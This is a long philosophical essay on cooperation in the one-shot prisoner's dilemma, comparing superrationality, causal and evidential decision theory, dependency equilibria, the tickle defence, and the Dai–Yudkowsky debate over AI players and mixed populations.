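Another argument for expecting people to choose as you do relies on their ability to reason. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, compares the prisoner's dilemma to dividing 507 by 13, since everyone who does the division correctly gets 39. If reasoning alone determines what to do, all rational players will make the same choice, so they can rule out the outcomes in which their choices differ. Each player then only has to compare the outcome if everyone cooperates with the outcome if everyone defects. Everyone does better if everyone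 cooperates, so they all cooperate.

Hofstadter calls players who reason this way *superrational*. His definition is recursive, because superrational players take into account that the other players are superrational too. Each must be rational, rely on the others being rational, rely on the others relying on this, and so on. The philosopher Lawrence Davis began defending a similar argument in 1977. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he aimed to show that cooperation is rationally required under certain conditions.

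In 1983, Hofstadter tried the problem on twenty friends, who could not consult one another. Each made a single choice, which applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each person would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter hoped that most would cooperate, but fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Some of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to superrationality, such as one who didn't want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal.

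Scott Buresh, one of the friends who defected, did use his own inclinations as evidence about the others. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and guessed that six or seven people would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. But he treated their choices as fixed when he made his own. He worked out that defecting would pay him about three times as much as cooperating in such a group, so he defected.

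With these payoffs, players must also be much more alike than with Leslie's for cooperating to be the better choice. Let p be the probability that an opponent cooperates if you do, and q the probability that they cooperate if you defect. Defecting gains you $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector, so the difference between p and q no longer determines which choice is better. Against each opponent, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting 5q + (1 − q), so cooperating is better when 3p > 4q + 1. Cooperating is therefore better if p is 0.4 and q is 0, but defecting is better if p is 1 and q is 0.6, even though the difference is 0.4 in both cases. A difference of less than a third is never enough. Having nineteen opponents doesn't help, because each one adds to the gain from defecting as well as the gain from cooperating.

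In his 2009 talk, Drescher stipulates the rationality that the argument requires: both players can find the choice that maximises their own payoff, each knows the other can, and so on. You can then predict the other player's choice by working out your own. If you were to cooperate, cooperating would be what correct solvers of the problem do, so the other player would cooperate too. Drescher thinks the argument may extend to people who never help each other directly. Your decision about helping one person may correspond to a third person's decision about helping you, even if the third person never learns what you did.

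The stipulation does not by itself show that correct solvers cooperate. A causal decision theorist can agree that they all reach the same answer but hold that the answer is to defect. To conclude that they cooperate, Hofstadter and Drescher must also compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, a step that causal decision theorists reject. The stipulation also leaves out most people. If the neighbours reason badly, or have never thought about the problem, we can infer nothing about them from what correct solvers would do.

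Believing that other people think as you do can make cooperation harder. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. If the other nineteen decide independently, holding back pays only when each of them is at least 88.6% likely to do the same. A player who feels a slight urge to press may conclude that everyone feels it, which is a further reason to press. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt".

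Three months after announcing his results, Hofstadter applied the idea to people in general. His stock examples of defection included walking on the grass, not voting, and wasting water in a drought. He also changed his argument, now writing that "to sample yourself is to sample the field", so a typical member of a group should act as if many others will do the same. This is close to Leslie's view, because a person can be typical without being rational or knowing that anyone else is.

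Hofstadter supported the point with a lottery he had run in his magazine column. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and readers could claim as many entries as they liked on one postcard. Fourteen people claimed a googolplex, a number too long to write out, and the prize shrank to practically nothing. He suspected that nearly everyone who claimed more than a million entries had expected to be the only one to do so. These readers were very similar, and one thing they had in common was that they didn't consider their similarity when they chose.

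Drescher was more cautious. He hoped that some weakened form of his "would be-if" relation would hold between people of limited rationality and still justify cooperating. But he called this an open question and knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of it.

### Likeness without a shared theory

Leslie thinks one person is a replica of another if they behave alike because of similarities in their natures, even if they are not rational or disagree about rationality. A man and a frog are replicas of each other to the extent that both pull back a limb from a pin. Leslie also describes colonels who, without any contact with one another, all refuse an especially disgusting order. They refuse because of their training, or the decency that survived it, and none of them needs to have thought about replicas.

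Lewis also allows for such cases. Davis had discussed partners who are alike because both are rational, and Lewis notes that partners may also be alike because they share the same sorts of irrationality. Badici adds that a player in a Newcomb problem needs to know only how the choices depend on each other, and need not know Lewis's view or think of the other player as a simulation. If this is right, a causal reasoner can be a useful replica of an acausal reasoner, and the resident's neighbours could be replicas of the resident without having read about decision theory.

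Leslie admits that a person will often be wrong to assume that many others will do the same, for example when thinking of starting a revolution against a tyrant. His colonels are a favourable case because they all refuse for the same reason, but the resident keeps off the grass for a reason that the neighbours lack. The fourth premise, that a difference in theory does not make people less alike, is therefore the most open to dispute.

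## How causal reasoning undoes the argument

A causal reasoner rejects the first premise of the argument from likeness. She can agree that an exact replica will do what she does, but she denies that this gives her a reason to cooperate with it. If she is right, how closely other people resemble her does not affect whether she should cooperate with them.

### The dominance argument

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 99, 1, 100 and 0, her case for defecting runs as follows:

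1. The other player will either cooperate or defect, and your choice has no effect on which.
2. If they cooperate, you get 100 points by defecting and 99 by cooperating.
3. If they defect, you get 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating.
4. Either way, you get 1 point more by defecting than you would by cooperating.
5. You should therefore defect.

In game theory terms, defecting *dominates* cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma points out that a player needs to know only her own payoffs to use this argument. She doesn't need to know anything about the other player, including whether they are rational.

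But she does need the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory describes a student who decides not to study because he reasons that the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. Causal decision theorists think isolated players are in a different position, because neither can affect what the other does.

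Lewis built this condition into a general formula for CDT. A *dependency hypothesis* is a full account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. You work out the value of an act under each hypothesis and weight it by the probability of that hypothesis:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Here each K is a dependency hypothesis. An isolated player has two to consider. Either the other player will cooperate whatever she does, or they will defect whatever she does. If the first has probability f, cooperating is worth 99f and defecting is worth 100f + (1 − f), which equals 99f + 1.

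Now suppose the players are certain to choose alike. An evidential reasoner uses a different f for each option, 1 when considering cooperation and 0 when considering defection, and so compares 99 points with 1. A causal reasoner uses the same f for both. She can infer that both players will get 99 or both will get 1, but not that her choice determines which. If both cooperate, she would have got 100 by defecting, and if both defect, she would have got 0 by cooperating. The encyclopedia calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious".

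Lewis would defect however alike the partners are, and he gives the same reason. He calls defecting "ratting", and writes that each partner "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted".

Some defenders of cooperation, including Davis, rely on the principle that people in the same decision situation act the same way. Spohn (2007) calls this the mirror principle in *Dependency Equilibria*. Spohn agrees that the players can rationally cooperate but finds the argument too quick, because joint defection also satisfies the principle, and the principle doesn't come with a theory of rational choice that would lead each player to cooperate.

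### Leslie's reply

Leslie compares his replica with an actor and objects that the dominance argument treats the two choices "as if they were disconnected". He adds that someone who defects against a reliable replica acts on the tiny chance that the replica will fail to match their choice at the last moment, and he calls the supposed advantage of defecting an "illusion of dominance".

A causal decision theorist will deny that defecting is a bet on a mismatch, because the dominance argument supports defecting even when a mismatch has no chance of happening. The argument depends only on what each act would cause, given what the other player will in fact do, so it doesn't matter how often the players' choices agree.

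Leslie also answers Lewis using Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor has a fast computer model of Leslie and watches which boxes the model takes. If Leslie takes the thousand, he quasi-causes the model to have taken its own thousand earlier, and the predictor sees this and leaves out the million. Leslie therefore thinks Lewis is wrong to say that taking the thousand makes no difference to whether the player gets the million.

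Both sides accept that the last part of this chain, from the model's choice to the empty box, is ordinary causation. They disagree about whether the model would have chosen differently if Leslie had. Leslie can't settle this just by pointing to a guarantee, since quasi-causation has to be more than a guarantee.

He also points out that few readers would press CONFESS after watching a replica copy their every gesture for hours. This is a difficulty for the causal theorist, who has to explain why so many people would hesitate. They may hesitate because the things we normally see copying us, such as mirrors and mimics, do respond causally to what we do.

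### What follows for two causal reasoners

Suppose that both players accept the dominance argument. Three claims about them are then true, and they are easy to run together:

- A causal reasoner has no reason to use the correlation between her choice and the other player's when she decides what to do.
- The two players' choices are correlated all the same, and both players defect.
- A causal reasoner who cooperates because of the argument from likeness has stopped being a causal reasoner.

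A causal reasoner can still use the correlation for other purposes. If someone offered her a bet on what her twin will do, her own leaning would be excellent evidence. In Hofstadter's experiment, Scott Buresh used his own inclinations this way and still defected.

The players' choices may also be correlated even if neither player affects the other. In a later paper, also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus call it a fallacy to infer probabilistic independence from the lack of causal influence, because a common cause can produce a correlation. They consider the defence that a causal theorist may treat a choice as an intervention from outside, with no causes of its own, so that two choices can't have a common cause. They reply that people's beliefs and desires cause their choices, and that two people's beliefs and desires may have shaped each other beforehand. Two criminals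 who worked together for years, for example, could have influenced each other in this way before the police separated them.

Causal reasoners can also think alike without having met. If each works through the dominance argument, both defect, and their choices match because they reason the same way. They get 1 point each, while two people who reliably cooperated would get 99 each.

Someone might try to rescue the players by explaining this to one of them, Ann. Suppose she cooperates because she becomes convinced that the other player, Bob, will do whatever she does. She is now an acausal reasoner, because she counts a dependence that isn't causal as a reason for acting. She could have cooperated and remained a causal reasoner if she had done so for a different reason, such as caring how many points Bob got. She might also have had causal reasons to change her disposition before the game, but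 that would have been a separate decision.

### Two copies of one program

Carlsmith thinks one version of the prisoner's dilemma shows that CDT is wrong. In it, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away and gives you both identical inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. Unless one of the computers malfunctions, you will both make the same choice. Whatever you write on your whiteboard, the copy writes on its own, so you couldn't make the two boards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars to do it.

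If you begin 99% sure that the copy will take the thousand, CDT values sending the million at $10,000 and taking the thousand at $11,000. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong figure, because if you send the million, the copy sends one too, and you should expect $1,000,000. A causal theorist can answer that the $10,000 is an average, not a forecast of what you will have after sending the million. It averages what you would get if the copy sends the million and what you would get if it takes the thousand, weighted by how likely you thought each was before treating your own act as evidence.

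Carlsmith says that outcomes in which the copies act differently "aren't on the table". A commenter replied that one of the two remaining outcomes isn't either. If both copies take the thousand, then given the program and its inputs, nothing else could have happened. One can then prove that if you had sent the million, your copy would have done so too, and you would be a million dollars richer. But one can also prove that your copy would still have taken the thousand, and you would have nothing. Both proofs work because their premise is impossible. Schwarz raised the same difficulty for functional decision theory.

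This is a problem for both sides. Carlsmith needs the first conditional, and the causal theorist needs the second to say that you would have lost a thousand dollars by cooperating. A program can avoid the problem only until it knows what it will do. A causal reasoner soon knows this, because once it recognises that one act dominates the other, it can work out, without knowing anything about its copy, that it will defect.

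As with the traveller and his double, whether both systems would have cooperated if one had depends on what else we suppose was different. If the programmer had installed another decision theory before anyone made the copy, both would have cooperated, as Carlsmith's conditional requires. If a fault had flipped one computer's output, only that system would have cooperated, as the causal theorist's conditional requires. A causal theorist can add that the first case might give the programmer a reason to install a different theory, but that the program can no longer bring this about.

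### Cooperation as an equilibrium

Game theory can make the evidential argument precise without settling what would have happened. It usually starts from a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

Correlation between the players doesn't change this by itself. In the *correlated equilibria* that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator might pick a pair of acts at random and tell each player only their own part. Each player then asks whether they could gain by doing something else while the other player's behaviour stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate could always gain by defecting, so joint defection is again the only equilibrium.

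Spohn's alternative, the *dependency equilibrium*, has each player maximise expected payoff conditional on their own act. Let P be a probability distribution over pairs of acts, which represents what the players believe about both choices. It is a dependency equilibrium if the following holds for each player, for every act a that has a positive probability and for every alternative a′:

Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

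Here b runs over the other player's acts. The condition is the evidential formula applied to both players at once.

If both players are certain to cooperate, defecting has probability zero, so the probability of the other player's act given that you defect is undefined. Spohn and colleagues avoid this problem by using a sequence of distributions that approaches P and gives every act a positive probability. For example, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses a sequence in which one joint act has probability (r − 1)/r and the other 1/r. If the first is joint cooperation and the second is joint defection, the distributions approach certain cooperation as r grows. When r is 100, the players both cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. For every r, a player's expected payoff is 99 given that they cooperate and 1 given that they defect. Joint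 cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

Joint defection is also an equilibrium, and there are others between it and joint cooperation. Spohn uses payoffs of 2 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. In one family of equilibria, each player cooperates with some probability x. The probability that one player cooperates is (1 + x)/2 given that the other cooperates and x/2 given that the other defects. These probabilities always differ by exactly one half, which makes the two acts equally good with these payoffs. If x is one half, for example, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and either act has an expected payoff of 1.5.

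Spohn proves that any pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* extends this result to players who are uncertain about one another's values, and concludes that dependency equilibria alone do little to narrow down which outcomes to expect. Some dependency equilibria are bad for everyone. Suppose that two players get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. In one equilibrium, each player is sure that the other will choose differently, whichever option they pick themselves, and both get nothing.

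Under this definition, joint cooperation is consistent with both players reasoning evidentially, but whether they cooperate depends on beliefs that the definition doesn't supply. Spohn suggests that these beliefs could come from a common cause of the players' decisions, without supposing that each player thinks their act causes the other's. The players can also break the link between their decisions, and he says they defect if they do.

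### When one player always defects

Suppose that Ann maximises her conditional expected payoff but Bob decides by CDT, and that Ann knows this. She therefore gives zero probability to Bob cooperating, whether she cooperates or defects. She would get nothing by cooperating and 1 point by defecting, so she defects too. They no longer both cooperate, even though Ann reasons exactly as she would with a partner who shared her theory. Spohn and colleagues prove more generally that no player in a dependency equilibrium can expect less than they could guarantee themselves, which here is the 1 point from defecting.

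This result requires Bob to defect in every case, and his being certain to defect isn't enough. If Ann is also certain to defect, the certainty that Bob will defect doesn't determine what she should believe about him if she cooperates. She could consistently believe that if she cooperates, he does too. That belief would give her an evidential reason to cooperate, so she would no longer be content to defect.

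Ann may also be unsure how Bob reasons. Let w be the probability that he is an evidential reasoner whose choice always matches hers, and suppose that otherwise he is a causal reasoner who always defects. Cooperating is then worth 99w to her and defecting is worth 1, so she should cooperate if w is greater than 1/99. She might therefore cooperate with someone who is very probably a causal reasoner, but only because he might not be one.

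*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* divides players similarly and assumes that the acts of people with other decision procedures are independent of the cooperators' acts. This assumption could fail if people who follow different theories sometimes make the same mistakes.

### Correlated mistakes

Mistakes can create a correlation even between two causal reasoners, but not if the mistakes are independent. Suppose that Ann and Bob both intend to defect, but each independently presses the wrong button in one game out of a thousand. Bob is then no more likely to cooperate when Ann does than when she doesn't. Her expected payoff is 0.099 if she cooperates and 1.099 if she defects, so the evidential formula also favours defection. If the players' acts are independent in every distribution in the sequence, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria.

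The mistakes might instead have a common source, such as a flaw in a program that someone later copied. Suppose that each player still slips once in a thousand games, but that half of one player's slips coincide with the other's. A million games would then typically go like this:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 500 games | 500 games |
| Ann defects | 500 games | 998,500 games |

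Ann averages 49.5 points in the games in which she cooperates by mistake and about 1.05 in the rest. If c is the probability that one player cooperates by mistake given that the other does, the conditional expected payoff of cooperating is 99c, however rare the mistakes are. The conditional expected payoff of defecting approaches 1 as mistakes become rarer, so players who used the evidential formula with these beliefs would prefer to cooperate if c were greater than 1/99.

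Joint defection is still a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition, which requires only that some suitable sequence exists, and independent mistakes provide one. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter treatment of acts with zero probability, under which some Nash equilibria are not dependency equilibria. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead states directly what each player believes about the others given an act that never happens, which makes it clear that these beliefs are part of the equilibrium.

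If Ann and Bob are causal reasoners, correlated mistakes give them no reason to change what they do. Each puts the chance that the other will slip at one in a thousand, whichever act they consider, and defecting comes out 1 point ahead. Even an evidential reasoner could not exploit the pattern just by cooperating on purpose, because the record shows how often Bob slips when Ann slips, and choosing to cooperate is not evidence that a faulty button or circuit has misfired.

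A mistake in reasoning would be different. By a causal theorist's standards, Ann makes a mistake if the argument from likeness persuades her. If she and Bob tend to fall for the same arguments, and he has come across this one, her being persuaded is evidence that he has been persuaded too.

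## Acting on a reason that others do not have

Now suppose that Bob has never come across the argument from likeness, and that Ann knows this. She also knows that she leans towards cooperating because the argument convinced her. It is not clear that she can then learn anything about Bob's choice from making her own.

### What an act reveals once its reason is known

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern illustrates screening off with the weather. Once we know the weather, ice cream sales are no longer evidence about sunscreen sales. A fact T screens off a state S from an act A when P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

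The same thing can happen between players. Suppose that Ann and Bob are siblings with the same temperament, which is equally likely to be trusting or wary. Trusting people cooperate 80% of the time and wary people 20% of the time, and apart from the shared temperament the two choose independently. Ann gets 99 points if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 100 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If she doesn't know her temperament, her cooperating is evidence that both are trusting, so Bob cooperates with probability 0.68 if she cooperates and 0.32 if she defects. Under the evidential formula, cooperating is then worth 67.32 points and defecting 32.68. If she learns that she is trusting, Bob's probability of cooperating becomes 0.8 whatever she does. Cooperating is then worth 79.2 points and defecting 80.2, so even an evidential reasoner defects.

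The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey used this idea to argue that EDT doesn't have the odd consequences its critics claim it has. Their argument is known as the *tickle defence*. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name by imagining a player in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has checked her finger, her choice gives her no further evidence about the million, so under EDT she should take both boxes.

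Real players have no such tickle. Eells argued that sophisticated ones have a substitute, the *metatickle*, which is knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If an act and a state are correlated and neither causes the other, something causes both.
2. In a rational person, this common cause can produce the act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
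3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Once she takes them into account, the act is no further evidence about the common cause, or about the state.

Jeffrey reached the same conclusion without needing a common cause. People act on the beliefs and preferences they have at the end of deliberation, and by then they know what those are. He applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a prisoner who has settled which act she prefers knows "nearly as much" about the other prisoner's choice as she will know after acting.

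In its strongest form, the defence applies to everyone, including a twin. It leads an evidential reasoner to defect in every prisoner's dilemma in which she knows her own mind. This suits people who want EDT to agree with CDT, but an acausal reasoner who hopes to cooperate with her twin has to reject some part of the defence. One possible reply draws on Yudkowsky's example of two calculators. Someone can know the calculators' exact physical states without having worked out the answer, and Ann may likewise know exactly which argument she is weighing without yet knowing its conclusion. When she works that out, she learns what her twin will conclude from the same argument. Jeffrey's point holds again once she has finished, but she has already chosen by then.

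Ann learns nothing about Bob in this way, because he isn't weighing the argument. So she can reject the tickle defence for her twin and still accept its conclusion for people who don't share her reason for acting.

### Doubts about self-knowledge

People often don't know their own beliefs and desires as well as Eells assumed. Suppose Ann is 99% sure that she is trusting. Cooperating would make her slightly surer, and Bob's probability of cooperating is about 0.022 higher given that she cooperates than given that she defects. That is still about twice the threshold of 1/99. The evidential formula favours defecting only if she is more than 99.5% sure of her temperament. With Spohn's payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, the difference must exceed 0.5 for the formula to favour cooperating, but it is only 0.36 even if she knows nothing about her temperament.

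Ann can't necessarily exploit the remaining doubt by cooperating on purpose. The 80% and 20% figures describe people who follow their temperament. If she cooperates because of this calculation, she knows that her choice came from a calculation Bob hasn't done. The case would be different if trusting people also found such calculations more convincing, because then the fact that she was convinced would be a sign of something Bob shares.

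Self-knowledge may also not be enough if people don't always do what they choose. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* points out that knowing one's own mind screens off a state from the *choice*, but the evidential formula requires the state to be screened off from the *act*. The agent must therefore also believe that any tendency for her choices to misfire is symmetric. When slips are correlated, like those of Ann and Bob, self-knowledge screens off the state from the choice but not from the act.

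Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation may never reach the state that Eells and Jeffrey describe. In his model, which Huttegger sets out for Newcomb's problem, a person starts out unsure what she will do and gradually moves towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. As she becomes surer of either act, she knows her own mind better and the conditional difference shrinks.

Suppose, with invented numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, that x is Ann's probability that she will defect and the conditional difference is 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when x is 0.5 and 0 when she is certain either way. While x is between about 0.003 and 0.997, the difference is above 1/99 and she drifts towards cooperating. Below 0.003, defecting looks better and she drifts back. She therefore settles near 0.003, almost certain to cooperate but, as Skyrms puts it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian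 doubts". She ends up certain of defecting only if she begins above 0.997.

Eells replied that a person who feels some urgency about acting will avoid getting stuck in indecision, and that this leads her to take both boxes. Huttegger objects that a taste for quick decisions isn't part of EDT, so Eells has in effect proposed a new theory. In Skyrms's model, the conditional difference vanishes only as the person becomes certain what she will do. Huttegger's own repair has her expect it to vanish by the time she finishes deliberating, even if she finishes undecided. She may at first become more inclined to take one box, but the difference keeps shrinking, and once it is small enough she becomes more inclined to take both, until she is certain that she will. On this account, EDT and CDT still conflict for people who expect not to be fully effective as agents.

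*Metatickles and Ratificationism* also argues that the deliberation Eells describes can end in the wrong act even if it removes every misleading correlation. The defence works as intended when one act dominates, but some Newcomb-like problems have no dominant act. The prisoner's dilemma has one, but the lawn case does not quite, because a resident who is the one walker too many may lose more than the shortcut is worth.

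Most of this dispute is about whether self-knowledge can remove a correlation that existed when deliberation began. If Bob's choice was never correlated with whether Ann accepts the argument, there is none to remove, so a sceptic about the tickle defence can agree that she should expect nothing from him in return.

### A mixed population

Ann will seldom know this much about the other player. Usually she will know, at best, roughly how many people reason as she does. Suppose that a fraction f of a large population, including Ann, are acausal reasoners who all choose alike, and that everyone else always defects. If Ann meets someone at random, her calculation is the same as when she was unsure how Bob reasoned, with f as the chance of meeting another acausal reasoner. The conditional difference p − q is f. With payoffs of 99, 1, 100 and 0, she should again cooperate if f is above 1/99. With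 payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, cooperating is worth 2f points and defecting is worth 1, so f has to be above 1/2.

The table gives average points per game for a few values of f.

| Payoffs | Acausal share (f) | Acausal reasoners, if they cooperate | Causal reasoners, if the acausal ones cooperate | Everyone, if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 1, 100, 0 | 0.5% | 0.495 | 1.495 | 1 |
| 99, 1, 100, 0 | 2% | 1.98 | 2.98 | 1 |
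| 99, 1, 100, 0 | 80% | 79.2 | 80.2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3, 0 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3, 0 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1 |

When the acausal reasoners cooperate, the causal reasoners always average 1 point more, because both groups meet the same mix of people and defecting gains a point each time. An acausal reasoner can accept this because her choice in the second row, for example, is between 1.98 points and 1, not between her own average and a causal reasoner's.

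Adding causal reasoners makes f smaller. In a town of a thousand people with twenty acausal reasoners, f is 0.02 and the twenty should cooperate. If a thousand causal reasoners move in, f falls to 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.99 points, and the twenty should now defect, even though they are as similar to each other as before.

Ann's choice is not affected if some causal reasoners cooperate for reasons of their own, as neighbours might keep off the grass to avoid wet shoes. Suppose that 60% of them do, and that f is 0.005. Ann expects 59.6 points if she cooperates and 60.1 if she defects. Most of the people she meets will cooperate, but nearly all of them will do so whatever she does, so p − q is still only 0.005.

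The acausal reasoners may not be perfectly alike either. If r is the conditional difference between any two of them, the difference for a random opponent is f × r. When a tenth of the population are acausal reasoners (f = 0.1) and r is 0.2, the difference is 0.02, which is enough with the lopsided payoffs but far too small with the others.

All of this assumes that Ann can't tell which people reason causally. If she could, she would defect against them and cooperate with the rest.

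### Dai and Yudkowsky on independent players

In 2009, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky argued on LessWrong about who belongs in f. They discussed two people who each build an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them, when neither can prove to the other how their AI works. Dai held that each builder should want an AI that defects, because the builders' minds were not logically related and their decisions were "logically independent". He argued that if Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory ruled out defecting, a builder would pick a different theory or add an exception.

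Yudkowsky replied that this contradicted itself, because Dai had applied one piece of reasoning to all the builders and predicted that they would all defect. Their decisions might be physically independent, he said, but they were logically "extremely dependent". He thought that anyone who predicts a stranger's choice by working out the smart thing to do is already guessing the output of the stranger's reasoning. He asked Dai to imagine watching deals between civilisations from different stars. If the first three ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the fourth to end that way too, although the civilisations had developed separately.

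This argument gives good reason to think that the builders' choices are correlated with one another, but weaker reason to think that everyone's choices are correlated with Ann's. If everybody else accepts the dominance argument, she can confidently predict that they will defect. The conditional difference between her choice and theirs can still be zero, because they would have accepted the argument whatever she concluded. Yudkowsky's reply worked against Dai because Dai was proposing to reason just as he expected the other builders to reason, which isn't true of someone whose line of thought few others share.

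Yudkowsky accepted this consequence. He said that his theory tells people to cooperate if doing so makes the other player's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. It does not tell them to cooperate with everyone, or even with everyone who follows the theory. A follower "will of course defect" against a player whose choice doesn't depend on the follower's in this way. He added that if most agents chose for many different reasons, the rare followers of his theory would be right to defect, but he doubted that intelligent agents are so varied.

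Dai answered with the case of a builder whose brain lesion makes him defect without harming his skill at building AI systems. If everyone else's systems cooperated, he would take "everyone else's lunch money". Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible if the lesion was rare and unpredictable. If such exceptions became common, followers of Yudkowsky's theory would no longer be confident of meeting one another and would start to defect, as they do in the mixed population when f falls below the threshold.

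Dai then tried to formalize the problem. He imagined some species to whom Yudkowsky's view is obvious, others to whom Dai's is obvious, and others whose members disagree. Some members of the divided species have no strong intuition and prefer to settle the question by a formal method, and he placed himself and Yudkowsky's readers among them. He argued that the decisions of these undecided people could be correlated only with those of other undecided people and of AI systems that follow timeless decision theory. If undecided people were rare in the universe, they would do better to build systems that defect. He soon qualified this, writing that "this logical correlation stuff is hard to think about." Intuitions, he noted, come from unconscious computations that might resemble explicit reasoning, so the correlation could extend further, though imperfectly.

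He also devised a game in which following Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory seems to lose. Two of the three players are AI systems that follow the theory and can't modify themselves. You design the third, and the other two read your design before the game starts. Two randomly chosen players then play one prisoner's dilemma without knowing which opponent they face. Each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If you submit a causal reasoner, each of the other two, when chosen, has an even chance of facing the other. It expects 2.5 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and your player defects and gets 6 whenever it plays. If you submit a third player that follows timeless decision theory, everyone cooperates and your player gets 5.

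Yudkowsky replied that he too had seen how someone might defect alone and get away with it if they had "unusual reasons", but he thought this was much harder than Dai implied. People can't all act on unusual reasons and end up doing the same thing. If submitting a causal reasoner is the sensible choice, other designers will notice too, which makes it hard to explain where the two cooperative systems came from. Someone also can't escape from a large group of similar reasoners by adding some randomness to their decision, because the others will think of the same trick. He accepted that a small group whose members resemble one another and nobody else might benefit from defecting, since their choice would barely change the odds that an opponent defects. But if every small group reasoned this way, together they would form a large one. He said his understanding of these questions was still shaky.

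His doubt applies to people who understand the case for cooperating and look for a reason to defect anyway. Bob never considered that case, so he doesn't need an unusual reason to defect. Among causal reasoners, the dominance argument is the usual reason for defecting, and Ann's reason for cooperating is unusual.

In a 2026 comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a reader returned to the three-player game and attributed the problem to the players' goals. Later formal versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), Dai's own theory, were meant for games in which all players rank the outcomes the same way, which include Newcomb's problem but not the prisoner's dilemma. An earlier post, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, had made the point more fully. When all players have the same utility function, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to follow UDT, and this gives each player the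 highest possible expected payoff. The post concludes that a player can adopt UDT in such games without assuming that the others have.

If Ann and Bob both cared only about their combined score, then with payoffs of 99, 1, 100 and 0, Ann would add 98 points to the total by cooperating, whatever Bob did. She could ignore his theory of choice, and cooperating would also be her best choice under the causal formula. But Ann and Bob each want points for themselves, just as each system in Dai's game has its own goal, so Ann's reason for cooperating depends on how many people share it.

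### Ninety-nine logical reasoners and one causal reasoner

The online reference site Arbital describes a larger version of Dai's example in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament*, where LDT stands for logical decision theory. Ninety-nine logical reasoners and one causal reasoner play a tournament in which everyone meets everyone else once. The logical reasoners all move together, and the causal reasoner defects whatever they do. With payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, the totals are as follows:

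| | Each logical reasoner | The causal reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| The logical reasoners cooperate | 98 × 2 + 0 = 196 | 99 × 3 = 297 |
| The logical reasoners defect | 99 × 1 = 99 | 99 × 1 = 99 |

The logical reasoners cooperate because 196 points is more than 99. The causal reasoner gets 101 points more than each of them and does nothing to earn their cooperation.

Causal decision theory (CDT) succeeds here only when few enough players use it. With fifty-one logical reasoners and forty-nine causal ones, each logical reasoner gets 100 points by cooperating, one more than if they all defected, and each causal reasoner gets 201. If one more logical reasoner takes up CDT, the remaining fifty would get only 98 points each by cooperating, so they defect and everyone gets 99. The convert loses one point by switching, and the other causal reasoners lose more than half of theirs.

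The tournament threatens a claim popular with defenders of the logical theories, that agents lose nothing by switching to these theories from CDT and can then handle more kinds of problem. Arbital gives two replies. The first adds a player called LDT-Prime, a logical reasoner whose procedure differs from the others' just enough that its choices don't vary with theirs. If it replaces one of the ninety-nine, it defects against the remaining ninety-eight and scores 295 points, the same as the causal reasoner. It would also do better than a causal reasoner in other Newcomb-like problems. The advantage in the tournament therefore comes from differing from the majority, which doesn't require CDT.

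The second reply is that the tournament is unfair. Suppose a logical reasoner and a causal reasoner each take a turn in the same seat, against the same ninety-eight logical reasoners. The logical reasoner scores 196 and the causal reasoner scores 294. A causal reasoner thinks the two face the same test, because the seat and the opponents are the same. On the logical view, they have different options, because the logical reasoner's opponents would defect if it did, whereas the causal reasoner's opponents cooperate regardless.

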